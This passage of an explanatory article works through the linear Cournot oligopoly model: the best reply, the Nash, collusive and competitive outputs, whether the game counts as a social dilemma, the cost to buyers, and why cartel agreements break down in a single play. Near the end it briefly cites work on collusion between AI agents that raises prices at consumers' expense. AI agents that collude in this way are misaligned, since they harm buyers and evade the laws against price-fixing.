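# Cournot oligopoly as a social dilemma: collusion, Nash equilibrium and the approach to perfect competition

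## The Cournot market and its three benchmark outputs

Cournot competition is an economic model of a market in which a few firms sell the same good and each firm decides how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price must be for buyers to take it all. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's output affects the price, and a duopoly is an oligopoly with two sellers. The model is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, the French mathematician who published it in 1838. Daughety (2019), in the dictionary entry *Cournot Competition*, describes it as the main model for studying imperfect competition and reports finding about 125 articles that explored or applied it in 16 journals from 2001 to 2005.

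Much of the model's interest lies in comparing total output under three kinds of behaviour. In the first, each firm pursues its own profit, given what the others produce. If the firms instead acted together as a single seller, they would produce less and charge more. If each ignored its own influence on the price, they would produce more than in the first case, and the price would fall to what the good costs to make. When demand and cost take a simple form, a few lines of algebra give all three outputs exactly.

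### Cournot's mineral springs

Cournot started with a single seller. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), he imagined a man who owns a mineral spring with healthful properties that no other spring has. The owner could ask 100 francs a litre, but he would soon notice how few people were buying and lower the price by trial until the spring earned him as much as it could. Because the water costs him nothing to produce, he maximizes his profit by maximizing his receipts. Cournot then considered a man who makes an artificial mineral water from a secret recipe and must pay for materials and labour. To maximize his profit, which is receipts minus costs, this producer expands output as long as an extra litre adds more to his receipts than to his costs.

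The extra cost of making one more unit is called marginal cost. Cournot thought it usually rose with output in farming and mining and fell with output in manufacturing, at least up to a point. He placed constant marginal cost, where twice the output costs twice as much, between these two cases. The standard textbook version of his model uses the constant case, which is the easiest to calculate with.

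In his seventh chapter, Cournot introduced competition by adding a second spring with its own proprietor. The two springs are identical in quality and supply the same market, so the price has to be the same for both. Each proprietor decides how much water to sell and seeks the largest income for himself "independently". Cournot stressed the word because, he wrote, consumers would be no better off than under a monopoly if the two came to an agreement. He then extended the case to three, four and any number n of proprietors. *Cournot-Bertrand debate* (2020) shows that the book follows the same order, from monopoly through duopoly and oligopoly to "unlimited competition" among many producers.

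Cournot assumed only that demand falls smoothly as the price rises. He thought this smoothness likely in any wide market, since even a small price rise will lead some buyers to cut back or to burn coal instead of wood. For small price changes, he approximated demand with a straight line. If the French consume 100 million kilograms of sugar at 2 francs a kilogram and 99 million at 2.10 francs, one could estimate consumption at 2.20 francs at about 98 million. The linear Cournot game extends that straight line to the whole range of prices.

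### Profit and the best reply

In the linear game, N firms choose their outputs at the same time. Write q for the output of one firm and Q for the total output of all of them. The price is

price = a − bQ

where a is the highest price that any buyer would pay and b is the amount by which the price falls for each extra unit on the market. (If the firms flood the market so badly that the formula turns negative, the price is simply zero.) Each unit costs c to make, so c is also the marginal cost. The gap between a and c comes up so often that it deserves its own letter, A = a − c. There is no market to speak of unless A is positive, since otherwise no buyer would pay even the cost of production.

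A firm earns the price minus the unit cost on everything it sells. Its profit is therefore

profit = (a − bQ − c) × q = (A − bQ) × q

The total Q in this formula includes the other firms' output, which makes the situation a game. As University of Toronto's *Cournot's duopoly model* explains, a monopolist's revenue depends only on its own output because it has no rivals, as does that of a perfectly competitive firm, because it is too small to affect the price. A duopolist's revenue depends on both firms' output.

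Suppose then that a firm expects its rivals to produce Y units between them. Its profit from producing q is (A − bY − bq) × q. Plotted against q, this is an arch. Profit is zero if the firm produces nothing, and it is zero again at q = A/b − Y, where the firm has pushed the price all the way down to cost. The top of the arch lies halfway between these two points:

best reply = (A/b − Y) / 2

A firm's best reply is the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. Setting the slope of the profit curve, A − bY − 2bq, to zero gives a best reply of q = (A − bY)/(2b). If the rivals' output is A/b or more, the price is at or below cost before the firm has sold anything, and its best reply is to produce nothing. Osborne's *Cournot's oligopoly model and the competitive model* goes through these steps for a price of 120 − Q and a unit cost of 30, where A is 90 and the best reply is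 (90 − Y)/2.

A second way of writing the condition shows what the firm is weighing up. One more unit brings in its price and costs c to make. It also lowers the price by b, and the firm bears that loss on all the q units it was already selling. At the best output, gain and loss balance:

price − c = b × q

The left side is the profit margin on a unit, and the right side is the revenue the firm loses on its other units because selling one more lowers the price.

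This also explains why a firm produces less when its rivals produce more. An extra unit from a rival lowers the price by b and so narrows the firm's margin, while the damage term on the right stays the same. The firm's last unit, which used to break even, now loses money, so the firm cuts back. Cutting back raises the price and shrinks the damage term, since the firm has fewer sales left to damage. Both effects close the gap at the same rate, so the firm cuts half a unit for each unit a rival adds, and total output rises by the other half. Economists call such outputs strategic substitutes. With curved demand the property can fail, and Daughety gives the condition for it, which involves how sharply the demand curve bends. The property always holds in the linear game, because the demand curve is straight.

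For example, if two firms face the price 130 − Q and each has a unit cost of 10, then A = 120 and b = 1, and each firm's best reply is 60 − Y/2.

| Rival's output | Best reply | Total output | Price | Profit from the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 900 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | 10 | 0 |

The top row is the monopoly case, where the rival stays out of the market and the firm produces 60. In the middle row, the firm responds to its rival's output of 40 by also producing 40.

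### The Nash output

If both firms produce 40, each is giving its best reply to the other, and neither has a reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines it as a collection of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only his own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, writes that in an equilibrium point "each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others". Like Cournot, he had in mind players who act independently, without collaboration or communication.

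The duopoly equilibrium is easy to check by hand. With the rival at 40, a firm that also produces 40 sells at 50 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. If it produces 41, the price drops to 49 and it earns 39 × 41 = 1,599. If it produces 39, the price rises to 51 and it earns 41 × 39 = 1,599.

For any number of firms, the condition price − c = b × q has to hold for every firm that produces anything. The price and the cost are the same for all of them, so their outputs must be the same as well. Nor can a firm sit idle in equilibrium. If others are producing, their margin is positive, and an idle firm could make money by selling a little at that margin. If nobody is producing, the margin is A and anyone could make money. So all N firms produce the same amount q, the rivals of any one firm produce (N − 1)q between them, and the best-reply formula becomes

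q = (A/b − (N − 1)q) / 2

which solves to

Nash output of each firm = A / ((N + 1)b)

In equilibrium, the price is c + A/(N + 1) and each firm's profit is A²/((N + 1)²b) (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025, *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*).

Cournot's own algebra leads to the same price. He derived a general equation for n producers with costs, valid for any demand curve. When unit cost is constant, it means that total sales equal n times the margin times the rate at which sales fall as the price rises. With straight-line demand, sales are (a − price)/b and fall at the rate 1/b, so the margin is A/(n + 1).

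Cournot used this equilibrium idea more than a century before Nash, so some economists speak of a Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, agrees that Cournot's book contains the first clear application of the idea in a precise mathematical model, but thinks the joint name is misleading. Cournot solved models of particular markets. When he turned to a second kind of market, in which one firm sells copper and another sells zinc to makers of brass, he remarked that he was using the same method of reasoning, but he did not generalize it. Nash defined the general concept, for any game with any number of players. Leonard (1994), in *Reading Cournot, Reading Nash*, is also wary of treating Cournot simply as a precursor, and traces how later economists came to connect the two men's work.

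Economists were slow to take up Nash's concept too. His first paper on it, a single page, appeared in 1950, when he was a 21-year-old doctoral student, and Giocoli reports only 63 citations to it from 1966 to 1983. Cournot's method had meanwhile met an objection. If firm 2's best output depends on firm 1's, why should the manager of firm 1 treat firm 2's output as given? Myerson finds the answer in the work of John von Neumann, who in 1928 described a strategy as a complete plan that a player chooses before seeing anything the others do, which makes the players' plans independent by construction. The answer is simpler still when the firms choose simultaneously and only once, because neither sees the other's output in time to react.

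### The collusive output

Now let the firms choose their outputs together, so as to make their total profit as large as possible. Total profit is (A − bQ) × Q. This is another arch, with its top at Q = A/(2b), which is what a monopolist would produce. The number of firms makes no difference to that total. Nor does the way they divide it up, since every firm has the same unit cost and it does not matter to the group who makes which unit. An equal split is the natural convention, and it gives

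collusive output of each firm = A / (2Nb)

with a price of c + A/2, halfway between the unit cost and the highest price any buyer would pay, and a profit of A²/(4Nb) for each firm.

In the example, the two firms produce 30 each, 60 in total. The price is 70 and each firm earns 60 × 30 = 1,800. That is 200 more than in the Nash equilibrium, so the game is a social dilemma for the sellers.

A firm acting alone counts only the revenue it loses on its own sales when an extra unit lowers the price, so it stops expanding where price − c = b × q, where q is its own output. A group counts the loss on every firm's sales, so it stops where price − c = b × Q, where Q is total output. Since Q is larger than q, the group stops at a lower total output.

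### The Walrasian output

The remaining benchmark is perfect competition, and its output bears the name of the economist Léon Walras. Here each firm takes the price as given. It looks at the going price, assumes that nothing it does will change that price, and decides how much to sell. With a constant unit cost its decision is crude. At any price above c it would like to sell without limit, at any price below c it would sell nothing, and at exactly c it does not mind how much it sells. Only at a price of c can the amount that firms are willing to sell match the amount that buyers want. The total is then A/b. Because the firms are indifferent, the theory does not settle who produces what, and an equal split is again a convention:

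Walrasian output of each firm = A / (Nb)

Profit is zero. In the example, the two firms produce 60 units each, or 120 in total, and the price equals the production cost of 10 per unit.

Economists define profit as what is left after every cost, including a normal return to investors, so a firm with zero profit still covers all of these. Cournot described such a case in his chapter on monopoly, in which a secret recipe is worth nothing to its owner, but the price of a litre of the product still covers materials, wages, the earnings of those who make and market it, and interest on the capital.

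Price-taking is odd behavior for a firm in a duopoly. When both firms produce 60 and the price is 10, either firm could cut its output to 30, raise the price to 40 and earn 900 instead of nothing. The Walrasian output is therefore a benchmark here rather than a prediction of what two profit-maximizing firms would do.

### The order of the three

| | Collusive | Nash | Walrasian |
|---|---|---|---|
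| Output of each firm | A/(2Nb) | A/((N + 1)b) | A/(Nb) |
| Total output | A/(2b) | NA/((N + 1)b) | A/b |
| Price | c + A/2 | c + A/(N + 1) | c |
| Profit of each firm | A²/(4Nb) | A²/((N + 1)²b) | 0 |
| *Example with two firms:* total output | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Price | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,800 | 1,600 | 0 |

The collusive total is always half the Walrasian total, and the Nash total is N/(N + 1) of it. The Nash fraction is two thirds with two firms and rises toward one as more firms join, but never reaches it. So for every N of two or more, the collusive total is the smallest, the Nash total comes next and the Walrasian total is the largest. With three firms, the totals in the example are 60, 90 and 120. When N is one, the collusive and Nash totals both equal the monopoly output. The order does not depend on linear demand, as Weisstein's *Cournot Competition* gives it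 for the usual model, in which demand only has to slope downward.

A price-taker ignores the fall in price that its own extra unit causes, a firm playing a best reply counts its own loss from that fall, and a colluding group counts the loss to all its members. The more of the loss firms count, the less they produce, which explains the order of the three outputs. Economists have built a family of models on this observation by giving each firm a belief about how its rivals would respond to a small change in its output. Different beliefs lead to competitive, Cournot or collusive results. Daughety credits the best-known version to Arthur Bowley in 1924, and adds that if firms' beliefs must match how their rivals would really respond, the result is Cournot's.

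### What the model assumes

Macmillan's *Oligopoly with Identical Goods*, a textbook chapter, names four assumptions: identical products, quantities as the thing firms choose, one market price for all, and simultaneous choice. The linear game needs several more. In full:

- The firms are identical. They sell the same good and have the same unit cost. Uchiyama, in *Cournot's Limit Theorem and the Cost Functions*, points out that Cournot used identical producers in his examples too.
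- Demand is a straight line.
- Every unit costs the same to make, however many a firm produces. There is no fixed cost, meaning an expense such as rent that does not vary with output, and no limit on a firm's capacity.
- The number of firms is given, and nobody enters or leaves.
- Every firm knows the demand curve and everyone's costs.
- The firms play once. There is no next year in which to reward or punish anyone.
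- Firms choose quantities, and the price settles wherever buyers will take the whole amount. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand attacked this assumption in 1883, on the ground that rival sellers would undercut each other's prices.

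## In what sense the game is a social dilemma

Two firms that each limit output to 30 units earn 1,800 apiece, compared with 1,600 in the Nash equilibrium. The Cournot game is therefore a social dilemma in the loose sense that all parties end up worse off than they could be when each pursues its own payoff. Some researchers use stricter definitions, and the game doesn't meet the best known of these. The loose definition also leaves out the buyers, who pay 70 a unit when the firms limit output and 50 in the Nash equilibrium.

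### The loss a firm ignores

When both firms make 30 units, each earns a margin of 60 per unit, or 1,800 in total. If one of them makes a 31st unit, the price drops by 1 and that firm earns 59 × 31 = 1,829, which is 29 more than before. Its rival still sells 30 units, but at a margin of 59, so it earns 1,770, which is 30 less. Their combined profit falls by 1.

The rival's loss is an externality, an effect of one party's behaviour on others who did not agree to it. A firm acting alone stops expanding where its margin equals b × q, whereas a group stops where the margin equals b × Q. The difference, b(Q − q), is the fall in price from one more unit multiplied by the rivals' sales, which is the loss the lone firm ignores. At the Nash output of 40 each, a firm that cut back by one unit would lose 1 and its rival would gain 40. Neither firm will cut back alone, although each would gain slightly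 less than 39 if both did.

Collusion, in the sense of holding total output below the Nash level, can therefore pay every firm, and a short proof covers any number of them. Dividing a firm's collusive profit, A²/(4Nb), by its Nash profit, A²/((N + 1)²b), gives

r = (N + 1)² / (4N)

Collusion pays better whenever (N + 1)² is greater than 4N, which is true for two or more firms because the difference, (N − 1)², is then positive. The ratio r is 1.125 for two firms, 1.8 for five and just over 3 for ten, so the proportional gain from acting together grows with the number of firms. The name "temptation ratio" suits r because it also measures how much a firm can gain by breaking a collusive agreement.

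### A strict definition and some weaker ones

Van Lange (2013) credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes as one of the first to formally coin the term "social dilemma", and adds that researchers have since defined it in various ways. In a social dilemma as Dawes (1980) defined it in *Social Dilemmas*, each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

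He also put this in symbols. Let D(m) be the payoff to a defector when m players cooperate, and C(m) the payoff to a cooperator when m players, including the cooperator, cooperate. In a social dilemma with N players, D(m) is greater than C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) is less than C(N). The first condition makes defection a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the others do.

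One of his illustrations, the "take some" game, has three players who each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A player who holds up red earns $3, but each red chip also brings a $1 fine for all three players, including the one who chose it. A player who holds up blue earns $1, with no fine for anyone. Switching from blue to red always earns a player $2 more and adds $1 to their fines, so red is dominant. If all three choose red, each ends up with nothing, whereas each would have earned $1 if all had chosen blue.

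The sociologist Peter Kollock, in a 1998 review also titled *Social Dilemmas*, used a weaker condition, that everyone in an equilibrium would be better off in some other outcome. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) likewise require the game's solution to be Pareto-suboptimal, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, require a unique Nash equilibrium and a unique outcome with the highest total payoff, and every player must earn more in that outcome than in the equilibrium.

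None of these requires a dominant strategy, and some games that Capraro and Halpern count as social dilemmas have none. In their Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical suitcases and lets each traveller name a sum in compensation. If the sums match, both get that sum. If they differ, both get the lower sum, plus a bonus for the traveller who named it and minus a penalty for the other. The best request is usually a dollar below the other traveller's, so neither has a dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, both ask for the lowest permitted sum, although they would much prefer that both ask for the highest.

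A third kind of definition comes from work on multi-agent learning, where several computer programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the dilemma through four payoffs in a two-player game. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the punishment when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, for sucker. The game is a social dilemma if

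- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the only one to cooperate;
- 2R > T + S, so the players cannot do as well by taking turns to exploit each other;
- T > R, which Leibo and colleagues call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

If greed and fear are both present, defection is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects held separately. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would get lighter sentences if neither confessed. Under this definition, however, either motive alone is enough to make a game a social dilemma. Chicken has only greed, since a player whose opponent defects does better by cooperating. Stag Hunt has only fear, since a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

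### Two outputs make a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose now that the two firms may produce only 30 or 40 units, the collusive output or the Nash output. If one picks 40 and the other 30, the total is 70 and the margin is 50, so they earn 2,000 and 1,500. The payoffs, with the row firm's profit first, are:

| | Rival produces 30 | Rival produces 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm produces 30** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,500, 2,000 |
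| **Firm produces 40** | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |

A firm earns 200 more by producing 40 than by producing 30 if its rival produces 30, and 100 more if its rival produces 40. Producing 40 is therefore the dominant strategy, but both firms earn less when each produces 40 than when each produces 30. Dawes's two conditions hold, as do all four inequalities, and both greed and fear are present. The turn-taking inequality must hold because joint profit is largest at a total output of 60.

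The same thing happens with any number of firms, as long as each must choose between its collusive output, l = A/(2Nb), and its Nash output, h = A/((N + 1)b). If a firm's rivals make Y units in total, choosing h instead of l changes its profit by

(h − l) × (A − bY − b(h + l))

The first bracket is positive because the Nash output, h, is larger than l. The second is positive as long as Y + h + l < A/b. This condition is hardest to satisfy when all N − 1 rivals produce h, when it becomes Nh + l < A/b. The Nash total, Nh, falls short of A/b by h, so the condition reduces to l < h, which is true for every N of two or more. The higher output is therefore dominant, and since r is greater than 1, all the firms earn less when they all choose it than when they all choose l.

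With three firms in the example, the collusive output is 20 each and the Nash output is 30 each.

| Rivals producing 20 | Profit from producing 20 | Profit from producing 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 0 | 800 | 900 |

The table differs in one way from the take-some game, where defecting is worth the same $1 whatever the others do. Here the advantage of defecting shrinks from 300 to 100 as the rivals expand, because extra output earns less when the others are producing more. With only two outputs to choose from, the advantage never reaches zero.

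### The full game has no dominant output

When firms can choose any output, as they can in Cournot's model and in real markets, Dawes's first condition fails because no output is dominant. A dominant output would have to be the best reply to every output the rival might choose, but the best reply in the example is 60 − Y/2, which changes with the rival's output Y.

Even between outputs of 30 and 40, the better choice depends on the rival's output. By the formula above, 40 earns 10 × (50 − Y) more than 30. Both earn 1,200 when the rival makes 50, and 30 is better when the rival makes more than that. Against a rival making 60, for example, an output of 30 earns 900 and an output of 40 earns 800. The two-output game was a prisoner's dilemma only because the rival could not produce more than 50.

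Ueda and colleagues call the game an example of a social dilemma because collusion pays more than the equilibrium. They also write that it is "not completely the same" as one, because typical social dilemma games offer just two actions, while a Cournot firm has infinitely many. The number of actions can't be the whole explanation, since some games with a continuous range of choices, such as the standard public goods game described below, have a dominant choice. No output is dominant in the Cournot game because a firm's best output depends on what its rivals produce.

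Whether the game satisfies the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues depends on which outputs are labelled cooperation and which defection. They note that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, and that applying their test requires choosing thresholds that separate cooperation from defection. If producing 30 counts as cooperation, for example, we still have to decide what counts as defection.

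| Output counted as defection | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Chicken |
| 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 | 900 | Not a social dilemma |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the defection output is between 30 and 45. Between 45 and 60, fear disappears, because a firm whose rival defects does better to cooperate. At 60, greed disappears too. The Nash output is the sensible choice for "defection", and Capraro and Halpern choose it for the games they study. Still, calling the Cournot game a prisoner's dilemma assumes a choice of outputs without stating it.

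The weak definition needs no such choice. The linear game has one Nash equilibrium, and every firm would earn more if all produced equal shares of the collusive total. Capraro and Halpern's version requires a single best outcome, whereas any division of 60 units between the two firms gives the same joint profit. They say that they assumed uniqueness to keep the calculations simple, and that the idea does not depend on it. The division does matter to the firms, however. At a margin of 60, a firm needs to sell more than 26⅔ units to beat its Nash profit of 1,600, so both gain only if each produces between 26⅔ and 33⅓.

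So the full Cournot game is a social dilemma in the weak sense but not in Dawes's sense. In a strict dilemma, an observer who sees a player cooperate knows that the player has given something up, because cooperation is always a sacrifice. But in a Cournot market, a firm that produces 30 may be holding back for the common good, or it may expect its rival to produce 60.

### Public goods and shared fisheries

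In the standard public goods game, each player decides how much of a budget to put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by a factor greater than 1 and shares it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. With four players and a factor of 2, a player gets back 50 cents for each dollar they put in, whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, even though everyone would double their money if everyone contributed their whole budget.

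CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a version in which four farmers choose whether to contribute to an irrigation system. One farmer, Kim, gets $2 less by contributing than by not contributing, however many of the other three contribute. She gets $22 if all four contribute and nothing if nobody does. This game fits Dawes's definition perfectly, but the Cournot game lacks that constant gap between the two payoffs.

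A shared fishery is much closer to the Cournot game. In a simple version, two boats share a fishing ground, and the fish get scarcer the more the boats are out. Each hour at sea costs 10 in fuel and brings in a catch worth 130 minus the total hours both boats fish. With units in place of hours, this is the running example with the same numbers. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, analyse a "tragedy of the commons" in which each player takes a share of a resource and earns that share multiplied by the fraction left over. Their game is the linear Cournot game with A and b both equal to 1, except that payoffs cannot go below zero. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* describes the Cournot game as "also known as the Tragedy of the commons".

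The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 article about herdsmen who overgraze a common pasture. He wrote that people easily overexploit resources that nobody owns, and CORE Econ mentions fish stocks among his cases. In Dawes's example, a pasture can feed ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each, but eleven only to 900 pounds each. A herdsman who adds a second bull then owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the herd as a whole loses 100 pounds. The Cournot firm that produces its 31st unit is in the same position, and the shared resource that the firms overuse is buyers' willingness to pay a high price.

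Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) argue in *The Role of Rivalry* that public goods and shared resources pose different problems, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Resources such as fish are rival, meaning that what one person takes is no longer there for others, and the paper shows that this rivalry prevents a single game structure from representing both problems. It also reports an experiment with one game of each type, in which the best outcome for the group was the same but the Nash equilibria differed. In both games, participants started near the group's best outcome and then drifted to that game's equilibrium. Sales in a Cournot market are also rival, so a fishery is a better comparison than a public good. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, places Cournot oligopoly and common-pool resource games in one formal class, in which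 a player's payoff depends on its own action and on a total of everyone's actions.

Apt and Schäfer measure how hard each dilemma is to resolve by its selfishness level. Suppose every player cares about its own payoff plus α times the sum of all the players' payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which the players' best joint outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. It is one half for a public goods game with four players and a factor of 2, and infinite for the Cournot game and the commons.

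The infinity arises because the collusive output maximizes joint profit, and the joint profit curve is flat at its maximum. If one firm goes from 30 to 30 + e units, its own profit rises by 30e − e², while joint profit falls by e². The ratio of private gain to joint loss grows without limit as e shrinks, so no finite α can offset the gain.

The Cournot dilemma is less hopeless than this suggests. With α equal to 1, each firm produces about 34.3 units in equilibrium and earns about 1,763, which recovers most of the 200 difference between Nash and collusive profits. With α equal to 10, each earns about 1,799. Output never reaches exactly 30, but it gets so close that the difference hardly matters. If the firms can choose only between 30 and 40, an α of 2 is enough for both to choose 30, since deviating gains a firm 200 and lowers the pair's joint profit by 100.

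### The buyers

Apt and Schäfer call the sum of the players' payoffs "social welfare" and the outcome that maximizes it the "social optimum". Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, do the same for a linear Cournot game between language models. This usage is ordinary in game theory and does little harm when the game models a fishery. In a market, it has the odd result that the monopoly price is the "social optimum", because the buyers are not players and the sum leaves out their losses.

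Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for the units they bought and what they paid. Under collusion in the example, the keenest buyer would have paid almost 130 for a unit priced at 70, and so gains almost 60. The last buyer would have paid only 70 and gains nothing. The average gain is 30, so the 60 units give a consumer surplus of 1,800. In general, consumer surplus is bQ²/2. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits.

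| Two firms | Collusive | Nash | Walrasian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Total output | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 3,200 | 7,200 |
| Total profit | 3,600 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 5,400 | 6,400 | 7,200 |
| Deadweight loss | 1,800 | 800 | 0 |

Deadweight loss is the surplus lost because some buyers who value a unit at more than it costs to make go without it. It equals (price − c)²/(2b). Under collusion, it is a quarter of the largest possible surplus, however many firms take part. At the Nash equilibrium, it is a ninth of that surplus with two firms, and smaller with more firms.

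When the two firms move from Nash to collusion, they gain 400 and the buyers lose 1,400, a net loss of 1,000. The buyers pay 20 more on each of the 60 units they still buy, which transfers 1,200 to the firms, and they lose another 200 because they no longer buy the other 20 units. The firms gain only 400 overall because they give up a margin of 40 on each of those 20 units, or 800 in total.

The oligopoly differs from the fishery because the revenue that firms lose by "overproducing" goes to the buyers. If the boats sell to a wide market at a fixed price, nobody gets the catch they lose by overfishing. The 31st unit costs the rival 30 but saves the buyers about 60, since it lowers the price by 1 on everything they buy. The net gain to everyone except the firm that made it is about 30.

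Dawes contrasts Hardin's herdsmen, whose self-interest harms the others who share the pasture, with Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, who serve the public by looking after themselves. He argues that Hardin and Smith don't disagree about self-interest, because they describe different situations. Both effects occur in a Cournot market, where firms that pursue their own profit harm one another and benefit their customers.

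If the buyers could join the negotiations, the dilemma would be reversed. Moving from collusion to the Nash equilibrium would gain them 1,400 and cost the firms 400, so a side payment of 900 from the buyers to the firms would leave both sides better off. Firms that "defect" to the Nash equilibrium still produce too little from the public's point of view. Going on to the Walrasian output would gain the buyers another 4,000 and cost the firms 3,200, so with side payments both sides would gladly leave the Nash equilibrium too.

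One can object that total surplus counts a dollar to a shareholder the same as a dollar to a customer. Dawes deliberately built his definition to avoid comparing one person's payoffs with another's. But to prefer collusion to Nash, someone would have to value the firms' money at more than three and a half times the buyers' money. The high price harms buyers equally whether the firms collude explicitly, with an agreement, or tacitly, without one. As *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) puts it, what harms consumers is "elevated prices, not the cognitive process producing them".

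The word "social" suits the Cournot game well enough if it refers to the group that faces the choice, provided one says that this group is the firms. A society that includes the buyers is better off when the firms fail to cooperate, but the term "social dilemma" has never really required that cooperation be good for outsiders. In one of Dawes's own examples, the soldiers in an army each do best to take no chances, and as a result they are all routed, which is presumably good for the enemy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects have committed a felony together, and the District Attorney has done his job when they both confess.

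What should be done about the dilemma does depend on the people outside the group. Dawes found that nearly all writers on pollution and overpopulation wanted government to change the payoffs, usually by coercion, so that people would cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion as the reverse problem, in which cooperation is undesirable. A classic example it gives is firms colluding, typically in secret and illegally, to raise prices at consumers' expense. Laws against price-fixing also use coercion, but to prevent the firms from cooperating.

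## Why a collusive agreement breaks down in a single play

Suppose that no law forbids collusion and the firms have agreed to produce only their collusive outputs. A firm can break the agreement secretly by producing more than its share while the others keep to theirs. It can also openly leave the cartel (the firms that made the agreement), which gives the others time to change their plans.

### Secret overproduction

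If the other N − 1 firms stick to the collusive output of A/(2Nb) each, they make (N − 1)A/(2Nb) between them. Putting that total into the best-reply formula gives

cheating output = A(N + 1) / (4Nb)

At a best reply the margin equals b × q, so profit is b × q². The cheating firm therefore earns A²(N + 1)²/(16N²b). In the two-firm example, the cheater makes 45 units instead of 30, the price falls from 70 to 55, and the cheater earns 45 × 45 = 2,025 instead of 1,800. Its rival, still making 30 units, earns 1,350, which is less than the 1,600 it would have earned with no agreement.

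Osborne, in *Collusion among oligopolists*, analyses a duopoly in which A is 90 instead of 120. Cheating there raises a firm's profit from 1,012.5 to about 1,139 and cuts its rival's to about 759. The cheating firm gains 12.5 per cent in both examples. A and b cancel out of the ratio of cheating profit to collusive profit, so the proportional gain depends only on the number of firms. Osborne notes that some countries, such as Canada, outlaw collusion, but that firms may find it hard to collude even without such laws, because the collusive outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

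| Firms | Nash profit | Collusive profit | Cheating profit | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 400 | 720 | 1,296 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 119 | 360 | 1,089 | 3.03 |

In every row, profit rises by the same factor from Nash to collusion as from collusion to cheating. This factor is the temptation ratio, r = (N + 1)²/(4N). Moving from Nash to collusion multiplies each firm's margin by (N + 1)/2 and its sales by (N + 1)/(2N). If one firm then cheats, it multiplies its sales by (N + 1)/2 and its margin by (N + 1)/(2N). Profit is margin times sales, so it rises by a factor of r in both steps. With two firms, the two multipliers are 1.5 and 0.75.

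More firms therefore have more to gain from colluding, and each of them also has more to gain from cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, make the same point and compare the two incentives with the Friedman index, which comes from a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman:

Friedman index = (collusive profit − Nash profit) / (cheating profit − collusive profit)

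In the linear game, the numerator (the gain from colluding) is (r − 1) times the Nash profit and the denominator (the temptation to cheat) is (r − 1) times the collusive profit, so the index is 1/r. It is 0.89 for two firms, 0.75 for three, 0.64 for four and 0.56 for five. Both the gain and the temptation increase as firms are added, but the temptation grows faster.

In a single play, though, the size of the index does not affect whether the agreement breaks down. Any gain from cheating is enough to undo it, and firms can gain by cheating whether there are two of them or ten. The index matters when the game is repeated and firms can punish each other for cheating.

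A less ambitious agreement is much less tempting to break. If two firms agree on 39 units each instead of 30, each earns 1,638, which is 38 more than in the Nash equilibrium. A firm that cheats does best by making 40.5 units, which earns it an extra 2.25. At 35 units each, the agreement gains each firm 150, and cheating adds about 56. The gain from cheating grows with the square of the cutback from 40 units, while the gain from the agreement at first grows roughly in proportion to the cutback. The gain from cheating disappears only at the Nash equilibrium of 40 units each, where an agreement gains the firms nothing. The linear game has no other Nash equilibrium, so the firms would break any other agreement that nobody can enforce.

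### Leaving the cartel openly

Now suppose that a contract binds the members to their quotas, but any firm may withdraw before production starts. The remaining firms see the withdrawal and then choose a new joint output that maximizes their combined profit.

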